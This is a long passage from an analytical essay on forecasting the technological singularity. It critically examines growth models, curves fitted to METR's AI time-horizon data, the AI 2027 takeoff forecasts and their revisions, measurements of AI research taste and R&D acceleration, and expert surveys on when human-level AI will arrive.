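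This is a good objection to predictions of infinite output, but a weaker one to predictions of a long boom. With α = 0.9, capital that is growing by 30% a year keeps growing by at least 15% a year until there is about a thousand times as much of it, which takes 33 years. Steady growth in the same equation requires α to be exactly 1. The value of α depends on how far better technology can make up for fixed supplies of land, energy and minerals, and it can't be measured because no economy without human workers exists.

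Bottleneck tasks pose a different problem. If machines did 90% of all work at no cost, but every product still needed people for the other 10%, in fixed proportions, moving everyone into the remaining tasks would raise output tenfold. Growth would then stop. Spread over ten years, the increase would be an extraordinary 26% a year, but still below Davidson's threshold. The limit would disappear if machines could also do the last 10%. AI that can do research but not build factories could therefore produce a burst of growth followed by a long wait, while AI with capable robots might not face the same limit.

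Ideas also get harder to find. In Roodman's full economic model, this needn't prevent an explosion, because output can still accelerate if investment in research grows faster than the difficulty. He estimates that, over the long run, advances in technology have close to zero effect on the return on research, but this estimate relies on the same rough data as his date. We can't tell from the long record whether ideas will become harder to find at the pace AI researchers would set. The answer also affects how fast AI can improve its own software.

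Laws and public resistance could slow the process too. Hanson doubts that they would hold for long, because cheap machine workers would create so much wealth that a ban would need "global and draconian enforcement" to prevent a black market. That argument is stronger for software, which people can copy secretly, than for power stations and mines. If the economy doubled every month, it would double 12 times during a year-long wait for a construction permit. Unless governments changed the approval process almost completely, permits would keep growth well below Hanson's pace.

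## Dates from curves fitted to AI progress

Growth statistics may show little until AI has already changed the economy, so some forecasters look for an earlier signal by fitting curves to measurements of AI itself. They most often use the time horizon published by METR, and have fitted exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped curves to it.

### What a time horizon measures

METR pays skilled engineers to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs AI models on the same tasks and fits a curve for each model showing how its chance of success falls for tasks that take the engineers longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

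METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model's time horizon describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI runs, because AI models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model also does not have an even chance at every task near its horizon. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work by a new freelancer than by an experienced employee.

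In March 2025 METR found that the best models had a horizon of about an hour and that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models, using new tasks because METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the old ones.

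The doubling time has clearly shortened, but the size of the change depends on the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision, enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228. The estimated doubling time since 2024 then fell from 109 days to 89, partly because the new tasks lowered the estimated time horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

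Equal proportional increases in the length of tasks AI can complete may also reflect unequal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, which could explain some of the apparent acceleration in those years.

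The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those human times as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to only about four months of progress at the current pace.

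An exponential curve gives a date only for a chosen threshold. If the length of tasks AI can complete starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month (167 hours) in September 2027 and a working year (about 2,000 hours) around October 2028. If the doubling time went back to seven months, those dates would be June 2028 and July 2030. Scenario models of automated AI research use thresholds of this kind.

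### A hyperbola through the same points

After METR measured GPT-5 in August 2025, a contributor to the forum LessWrong proposed that horizons were following a hyperbola instead:

H = C/(tS − t)^q,

where H is the horizon, tS is the date at which it becomes infinite, C sets the scale, and q sets the shape of the curve. This is the formula von Foerster used for population, for which q was 0.99. The table gives the dates for five values of q, along with the month in which each curve reaches tasks of a working month.

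| q | Month-long tasks | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 2025 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | April 2026 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | July 2026 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | October 2026 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | December 2026 | 11 December 2027 |

The date for q = 3 is two days after von Foerster's doomsday. The dates for q = 1, 2 and 3 have all passed without horizons becoming infinite. The curve for q = 4 also looks wrong, since it predicted month-long tasks by mid-October and METR reported a horizon of 27 hours in late November. The curve for q = 5 predicted about 120 hours by then.

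Another reader had already refuted the original case for the hyperbola in 2025 by checking its code. The code measured the hyperbola's errors in hours but fitted the exponential to the logarithms of the horizons. Fitting logarithms gives short horizons as much weight as long ones, so the exponential appeared to fit the recent, longer horizons poorly. When the second reader fitted both curves in hours, the exponential's total error was about half that of the hyperbola with q = 2. The exponential also fitted better when both curves were fitted to logarithms. The contributor accepted the correction. METR's own comparison, on models up to March 2025, also favoured an exponential.

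The refitted exponential doubled every four and a half months. Extending it to 20 November 2026 gives a time horizon of 24 hours, close to the 27 hours METR reported that day. The match is partly luck, because the tasks had changed and the curve was too low in between. It gives less than six hours for February 2026, when METR estimated about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6.

The original fit also showed signs of an exponential. Its error kept shrinking as q rose, until q reached about 40, and a hyperbola with a large q and a distant end date is almost the same curve as an exponential. Each extra unit of q delays the date when the curve reaches infinity by about six and a half months, which would put it around 2047 for q = 40. The contributor had ruled out values above 3, partly because such exponents are usually small in physics and partly because they assumed that an AI capable of month-long tasks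 would be only a few months from tasks of any length. The early dates came mostly from those two assumptions.

### A Tuesday in July 2034

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (Pedersen, 2026) gives a date of 18 July 2034, with a countdown to the millisecond. Pedersen called the exercise "unhinged", but explained the method carefully enough for others to see where the date comes from.

Pedersen collected five series: scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam for language models), the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that a dollar buys, the time between major model releases, the share of code written by the assistant Copilot, and the number of AI papers that mention "emergent" behaviour, meaning abilities that appear unexpectedly in larger models. For each series, Pedersen fitted

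x = k/(ts − t) + c

with many possible end dates ts, and looked for one that fitted better than earlier and later dates. Only the count of "emergent" papers had such a date. The other four fitted better and better as the end date moved further away, which means that they fitted a straight line best. If Pedersen had simply combined all five, the answer would have been whatever latest date the search allowed.

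Pedersen concluded that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them is accelerating. The test can't support the claim about machines. MMLU scores and Copilot's share of code are percentages, so they can't go to infinity however good AI becomes, and the Copilot series has only two points. Pedersen also fitted the logarithm of tokens per dollar, so a straight line there means exponential growth. The five series tested did not include METR's time horizons, which were doubling several times a year.

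The date is therefore about the use of a word in research papers. If the count has been following this hyperbola, it must leave the curve before July 2034, because researchers can't write an infinite number of papers. They might lose interest in the word, or the field might stop growing so fast. Neither would be a technological singularity, and the calculation doesn't connect the count to what machines can do. The count also doesn't measure whether people can make coherent collective decisions about AI, an ability Pedersen suggests they may have lost by July 2034.

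Soon after publication, a reader found three wrong MMLU scores. Pedersen corrected them, but the date did not change because MMLU had no influence on it. The date would also stay the same if machines improved much faster or stopped improving, unless researchers wrote more or fewer papers containing the word.

### Curves that level off

People who expect AI to slow down have made the opposite mistake. In early 2026, a team from Wharton, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, fitted several curves to METR's data and predicted that horizons would level off. The next model released after the analysis landed well above the predicted path, as Scott Alexander describes in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve).

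Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually flattens. Aircraft speed records flattened once each type of engine had reached its limit and nobody wanted to pay for a faster one. But a forecaster can know that a trend must end without knowing when. United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to stabilise, and energy forecasters repeatedly expected solar installation to level off, but both trends continued. An engineer could have estimated a ramjet's top speed from its design, but nobody has a comparable calculation for AI. Without one, Alexander would use Lindy's law and expect the trend to continue for about as long as it already has.

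A more elaborate forecast of a slowdown came from Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* They modelled AI's history as a sum of S-curves, one for each wave of research:

L(t) = a0 + Σ aᵢ / (1 + exp(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ)).

For wave i, aᵢ is the height at which it levels off, mᵢ is the year of fastest growth and wᵢ is how gradual the wave is. They fitted this to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The fit puts the fastest growth of the third wave, deep learning, in mid-2024 and has the wave fading between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough. A separate fit to the number of AI papers gave similar dates. They concluded that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

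The model accounts for 99.96% of the variation in the total, compared with 94.5% for a single exponential. This better fit is good evidence that AI research came in waves. But the data stop in 2023 and the supposed turning point is in 2024, so the slowdown is an extrapolation and the fit is poor evidence about when the present wave ends.

Their own results show how uncertain the forecast is. They also fitted separate curves to academic systems, industrial systems and joint projects, which together make up the total. Those three curves level off at a combined total of about 1,250 systems, while the curve fitted to the total levels off at about 1,740. Both versions give roughly 770 systems in 2023, so the same history supports two ceilings that differ by almost 40%. They also tried a formula that analysts use for financial bubbles, in which growth breaks down at a definite date. It accounted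 for 99.95% of the variation, so these data can hardly distinguish a series of S-curves from a curve with a singularity.

A count of systems also measures activity more than ability. Developers could release fewer models each year while each one did far more than the last. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes in METR's January 2026 tests. Horizons had reached 27 hours by November 2026, which should not have happened if AI progress had peaked in 2024. The forecast that deep learning will fade in the late 2030s is still open, because it depends on whether anyone makes the breakthrough that Jin and colleagues allow for.

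### Why early data cannot choose the curve

The table shows, in hours, three ways a time horizon might grow if it starts at one hour. On an exponential, it doubles every four months. On a hyperbola with q = 5, it becomes infinite after 40 months. On an S-curve, it doubles every four months at first but can never exceed 1,000 hours.

| Month | Exponential | Hyperbola | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
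| 4 | 2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 4 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 8 | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| 16 | 16 | 12.9 | 15.8 |
| 20 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 28 | 128 | 411 | 114 |
| 36 | 512 | 100,000 | 339 |
| 40 | 1,024 | infinite | 506 |
| 60 | 32,768 | – | 970 |

For the first 20 months, roughly March 2025 to November 2026, the hyperbola is at most about a quarter below the exponential, and the S-curve is within 3% of the exponential. METR's measurements are much less precise than that. Its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Planned Obsolescence, and all three curves would easily fit inside that interval. By month 40, the exponential reaches 1,024 hours and the S-curve 506, while the hyperbola is infinite.

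A better fit to past data is therefore weak evidence about the distant future. METR rejects S-curves for now because it has seen no slowdown, and adds that small changes in early data can move the ceiling of a fitted S-curve enormously. The same problem affects the end date of a fitted hyperbola. More precise measurements would help, but it would help more to have evidence about causes, such as whether AI is speeding up its own development or whether developers are running short of chips.

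### An infinite horizon without superintelligence

Even a real divergence in METR's measurements would not have to be a singularity. Let h be the length of a task in hours. The fitted chance of success is

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b·log2 h))),

where a sets the success rate on one-hour tasks and b is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 50% when a = b·log2 h, so the horizon is 2^(a/b) hours. With a = 1, an AI succeeds at 73% of one-hour tasks, and everything else depends on b.

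| b | Success on 16-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50% | 16 hours |
| 0.1 | 65% | 1,024 hours |
| 0.05 | 69% | about 1 million hours |
| 0 | 73% | infinite |

The AI in the bottom row has an infinite horizon only because longer tasks are no harder for it than short ones. It still fails at more than a quarter of one-hour tasks.

Something like this could happen in practice. Cotra, who now works at METR, points out in Planned Obsolescence that several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, but teams routinely split up a year-long software project. If AIs could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage while others did the pieces, and they might make progress on software projects of any size. She doubts that this would work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months. But human organisations already complete projects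 far longer than any one person could complete alone, without being superintelligent.

Results on METR's tasks may also carry over poorly to other work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful.

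## AI 2027 and forecasts from automated AI research

A curve fitted to past AI progress leaves out the feedback in Good's argument, in which machines take over the work of improving machines. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, has tried to forecast when this will happen. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI takes over coding in March 2027 and, if companies race one another, becomes superintelligent that December. The group has since moved its forecast dates several years later, then reversed most of that change.

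### From coder to superintelligence

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divided the takeoff into four milestones. For each one, they estimated how much AI would speed up research and how long people would need to reach the next milestone without help from AI or extra computing power.

| Milestone | Speed-up of research | Human time to the next milestone | Date in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
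| Superhuman coder: does the best engineer's coding, 30 times as fast | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher: does the best researcher's whole job, 30 times as fast | 25 | 19 years | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence: vastly better than the best person at every cognitive task | 2,000 | – | December 2027 |

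A speed-up of 5 means that one week of research with AI improves software as much as five weeks without it. "Vastly better" means that the superintelligent researcher's lead over the best human researcher, counted in doublings of skill, is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one at the same company.

The superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times as fast but research only five times as fast, because researchers still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. The figure of 25 is based mostly on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations.

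People working alone would need 4 + 19 + 95 = 118 years to cover the whole distance. To see how that shrinks to months, suppose that the speed-up rises smoothly from a to b during a step that would take people Y years. The step then takes

Y × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a) years.

This gives 4.8 months for the first step, 3.6 for the second and 1.9 for the third, or about ten months in all. Kokotajlo and Lifland ran a simulation that drew each number from a range and got a median of about a year.

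Their 80% interval for the last step runs from 2.4 to a million years of human work. At the upper end, the formula above gives nearly 1,700 years for that step, even with all the help from AI. So their 80% interval for the date of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. They say that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement, so the arithmetic mainly shows what their guesses imply together.

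### Titotal's objection

All the dates in the table follow from the arrival of the superhuman coder, which the group forecast separately in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*. One method extended the trend in METR's time horizons until they were long enough for AI to do all of a company's coding. In many of the simulated futures, the horizons grew faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. The group reasons that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the trend must go to infinity at some point.

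A pseudonymous writer called titotal criticised this model in detail in 2025, and the AI commentator Mowshowitz praised the critique as high quality in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. The main problem is that once someone has chosen the steeper curve, the measurements have little influence on the forecast date. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less, all the doublings add up to 50 months, wherever the time horizon starts. The curve reaches a working year of 2,000 hours in 34 months if it starts from one hour, and in 42 months if it starts from one minute. On an ordinary exponential, starting at one minute instead of one hour would add 30 months, compared with seven or eight on the steeper curve. METR's own data at the time favoured the exponential.

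Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted that titotal had found some mistakes, and they paid a $500 bounty. They did not accept the larger conclusion, because they thought superhuman coders by 2027 were still a serious possibility. That reply is reasonable, since a flawed model doesn't make an early date unlikely, but it means the early date rests more on the forecasters' judgement than on the model.

The group later conceded much of the technical point. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that extrapolating time horizons has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does, and people who disagree about the shape of the curve can get very different dates. The three now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means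 no speedup, so they estimate how quickly the excess over 1 doubles.

### Above and below one

Once AI does all the research, the length of the takeoff depends mainly on one number. Let r be the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If I is that total and S is the level of software, then S = I^r. Better software means more or faster AI researchers on the same chips, so suppose that the rate of research effort is proportional to S:

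dI/dt = c·I^r.

An exponent r above 1 gives a finite-time singularity and one below 1 gives slowing growth, as with capital in the dispute over explosive growth. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes three months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | 32-fold better software | 1,000-fold | Million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
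| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 10 months | 13 months | 14 months |
| 1.1 | 6% shorter | 13 months | 23 months | 35 months |
| 0.9 | 8% longer | 18 months | 3.6 years | 11 years |
| 0.75 | 26% longer | 25 months | 8.7 years | 97 years |

A thousandfold improvement takes little more than a year with r = 1.5 and almost nine years with r = 0.75, which is long enough for new chip factories to matter more than the software feedback. The time taken for the first 32-fold improvement differs by less than five months between r = 1.1 and r = 0.9, so someone living through the start of a takeoff might not know which kind it was.

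*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, from Tom Davidson's group at Forethought, estimates whether r is above or below 1 by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort, measured by the number of human researchers, has grown. Software has probably improved faster, which would put r above 1. In that case, the first AI systems able to automate all of AI development could produce far better ones within months, even with fixed computing power.

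### The shortage of experiments

Fixed computing power is also the first obstacle Forethought considers. Researchers learn by training and testing models, which takes chips, and a thousand extra AI researchers would have to share the same chips.

Suppose research effort is L^a · C^(1−a), where L is labour, C is computing power for experiments and a is the importance of labour. If C is fixed, doubling L multiplies effort by only 2^a, and the feedback accelerates only if r × a is above 1. If labour and computing power are equally important (a = 0.5), r must exceed 2. The takeoff with r = 1.5 would then slow down as it went, and the thousandfold improvement would take 4.4 years instead of 13 months.

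Forethought's historical comparison may also overstate r. Computing power for experiments grew enormously while the number of researchers also grew, so some of the progress attributed to researchers probably came from the added computing power.

The best answer to the computing bottleneck is that good researchers waste fewer experiments. The AI Futures Project rebuilt its model around this idea in December 2025, separating coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In this model, faster coding helps less as computing power runs short, while better taste gets more out of each experiment. Better taste alone can sustain the acceleration if it improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Otherwise, the intelligence explosion dies down until more chips arrive.

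In December 2025, Eli Lifland estimated a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow full automation of coding within a year, and 60% within three years, although he had co-written a scenario in which this took nine months. With his settings, the model gave 26% and 43%. He raised these figures partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy.

### Testing research taste

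*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured whether AI has this kind of taste. The test has eight open-ended research problems of the sort AI companies work on. The model under test designs experiments, a coding agent carries them out, and the model uses the results to design more. Each attempt ends after 40 hours on an H100 (a powerful AI chip) or 120 hours of elapsed time. Since every model gets the same coding agent, differences in programming ability should matter little. Twenty-four human experts also attempted the problems, with at least two on each, and the best human attempt on each problem set the standard.

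The score compares how much experimental computing a model and the expert need to reach the same result, so a model that needs half as much has twice the taste. The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the average human attempt. The leading score had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

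This is direct evidence against the view that AI can only carry out other people's experiments. The acceleration is less certain, because Sherburn also compared the final results that models achieved, and those kept improving at the old rate, doubling every 14.6 months. The two measures can easily diverge when an expert's progress on a problem has nearly stopped. The expert might then need twice as much computing to get a slightly better result, so a small gain in quality counts as a doubling of taste.

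TasteVal also gives the model its problem, and choosing problems is part of taste. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers agreeing with one another. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models picked similar broad directions but did much worse at matching concrete approaches. Both tests reward agreement with people, so a model with better ideas than the researchers would also lose marks. Still, the combined results suggest that AI is better at working through a given problem than at deciding which problems are worth working on.

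### AI at work inside Anthropic

Benchmarks can't measure how much AI speeds up a real company. In September 2026, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This figure measures the share of work Claude leads, not how fast the work goes. If Claude's 26% took no time and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast.

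METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated overall that the models were improving about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

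In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much extra labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress. That progress comes from both more computing power and better software. If each contributes half and only software speeds up, software progress has to triple for the total to double. Experiments also limit software progress, so if labour and experiments matter equally, tripling it takes nine times the labour. Cotra gets 4 to 9 times under a range of assumptions, then raises this to about 10 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times.

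These numbers also support the other side. If they are right, computing power is already holding research back, because roughly ten times the labour has produced only twice the progress. On the same simple assumptions, reaching four times the old rate would take about 49 times the labour, and more if ideas get harder to find. According to the summary of the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. But METR was observing a company at twice its old speed, and AI 2027's superhuman AI researcher improves software 25 times as fast.

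Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The 1.9 could be anything from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and including other developers' models lowers it to 1.4. METR also thinks causes other than AI helped start the acceleration in late 2025.

Anthropic has told investors that it may soon meet its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold.

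### From 2027 to 2032 and back

The name *AI 2027* misled some readers about what the group believed. In a reply to *Comments on AI 2027*, one of the authors explained that 2027 was roughly the most likely single year for a superhuman coder, but that their medians were later. Because the distribution has a long tail, 2027 can be likelier than any other year even though most of the probability falls after it. Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

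| Published | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder, model medians | 2027 to 2028 |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder, Lifland's own median | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding, Lifland's median | mid-2032 |
| By early 2026 | Full automation of coding, Kokotajlo's median | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding, Kokotajlo's median | mid-2028 |
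| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, all authors | probably in 2027 |

The events differ slightly. "Full automation of coding" means that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original superhuman coder also had to be 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The superhuman AI researcher comes later than either, so the change during 2026 is larger than it appears from the dates alone.

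In December 2025, the group changed its model more than its view of the evidence, and its dates moved three to five years later. Much of the shift came from a new assumption that AI would speed up research less before it had fully automated coding. Early results also seemed to support a delay. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They estimated that AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted.

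Kokotajlo's median forecast moved more than a year earlier in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. METR's later assessment contradicted the assumption that had pushed the dates back. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took the assessment to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, since assigning 80% of a doubling to AI gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. This speedup came five months earlier than in the original scenario. Their August model had given it less than a 4% chance of happening by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group.

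They then tried several ways of dating the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its work | late 2027 |
| Extend the extra uplift from each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software improvement can accelerate by itself | some time in 2027 |
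| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All of them now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The agreement between the methods is weaker support than it looks, because most of them start from the same company's recent acceleration. Replacing METR's factor of 2 with 1.3, which METR would not find surprising, cuts the part due to AI from 1.7 to about 1.2 and leaves much less for the group's model to explain. The full model is also a strange basis for the earliest date in the table, since the group had to discard more than 96% of the model's runs to match the present. The remaining runs may be right about November 2026 for the wrong reasons. The group describes its investigation of why the model failed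 as highly preliminary.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also complains that people should have moved months earlier, when the companies were already saying that their research had sped up. His caution about the date seems right, because METR's range is fairly wide and, in a self-reinforcing process, even small errors in estimating today's rate of acceleration lead to large errors in the predicted date.

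### Later dates and slower effects

Ege Erdil, a researcher whose growth models appeared in the economic debate, expects a longer wait. In a discussion published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 27 November 2026, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median for full automation was 2040. The gap between 2027 and 2040 exaggerates the disagreement, because a superhuman AI researcher could exist years before machines take over every job. It is fairer to compare his 20% by the end of 2028 with the AI Futures Project's 35–65% by the end of 2027, since both are for AI that beats the best human experts.

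The strongest argument for Erdil's later date is that research is limited by computing power, and perhaps by the ability to learn from the outside world, as well as by the supply of researchers. A company that automates everything its staff do at a keyboard could still have to wait for factories, experiments and customers. Thomas Kwa of METR applies the economists' bottleneck argument to a single job: if an engineer spends half their time on work other than coding, and that work is a strict bottleneck, even infinitely fast coding can at most double their output. The AI Futures Project replies that AI is now learning to do the other half too, and TasteVal supports this for one part of that work.

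In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the delay comes later, in adoption. Inventing a method, building a useful product and getting people to rely on it are separate stages, and the last can take decades because organisations have to change how they work. Electricity and computers both spread slowly. On this view, a model that can do a job in a test may be years from doing it in a hospital or a bank, so even a correct date for superhuman AI research would be little help in predicting when most people's lives will change.

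In a conversation summarised in *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan*, Cotra replied to Narayanan that AI companies might aim their systems mainly at AI and chip research, and not build a great personal assistant until the explosion had made it easy. Slow adoption elsewhere would then give no warning. She asked whether seeing companies let AI lead teams, make purchases and move large sums of money would change his mind. Narayanan said it would be "really strong evidence". Anthropic's 26% is partial evidence of this kind, because adoption inside the company took only months. But people still supervised the work, and it was all research and development, which is much narrower than what Cotra described.

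### If developers slow down

The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down substantially. The forecasters, like von Foerster, would be glad to see their forecast fail. They call for such a slowdown, with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe.

How much a slowdown delays the date depends on what people restrict. Under the April 2025 estimates, if companies worked at half speed throughout, the ten-month takeoff would take twenty months. If they built a superhuman AI researcher and then refused to use AI for further research, the next step would take 19 years instead of less than four months. A pause that let AI continue doing research but stopped companies from buying chips would have an effect between these two, depending on whether r × a is above 1.

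The condition also makes the forecast harder to score. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher and without any slowdown, that will count against the group, though it would not prove a forecast of "probably" wrong. If companies have agreed to slow down by then, people will argue about whether the slowdown was substantial enough to explain the delay, and the group has not said how large it would have to be. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though "not shocked", if there were no slowdown and nobody had anything close to such a system by the end of 2028.

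## Expert surveys and the record of past predictions

Since 1972, people have been asking AI researchers when human-level AI will arrive, though few of these researchers build forecasting models like the AI Futures Project's. Recent surveys put human-level AI around 2050, more than twenty years after the dates in *AI 2027*. The answers depend heavily on who takes part and how the question is worded.

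### Medians from 2013 to 2026

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a 2012–2013 survey of four groups on when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Of the 549 people asked, 170 replied. The median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance.

*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts. The largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a field that aims to build human-level AI. Their median was 2040, while the other three groups gave 2048 or 2050, so the headline date mainly reflects the views of AGI enthusiasts.

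AI Impacts has since surveyed researchers who published at leading AI conferences, using a stricter definition: "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted in 2016 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, or 15% of those invited. The final version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) presents these results alongside those of the 2022 survey of 738 people.

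The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). At least 264 of them took part between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* sets a demanding standard for AGI, requiring a commercial system to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost.

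| Survey | Respondents | What machines must do | Even chance by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 | 27 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 45 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | The same | 2060 | 38 |
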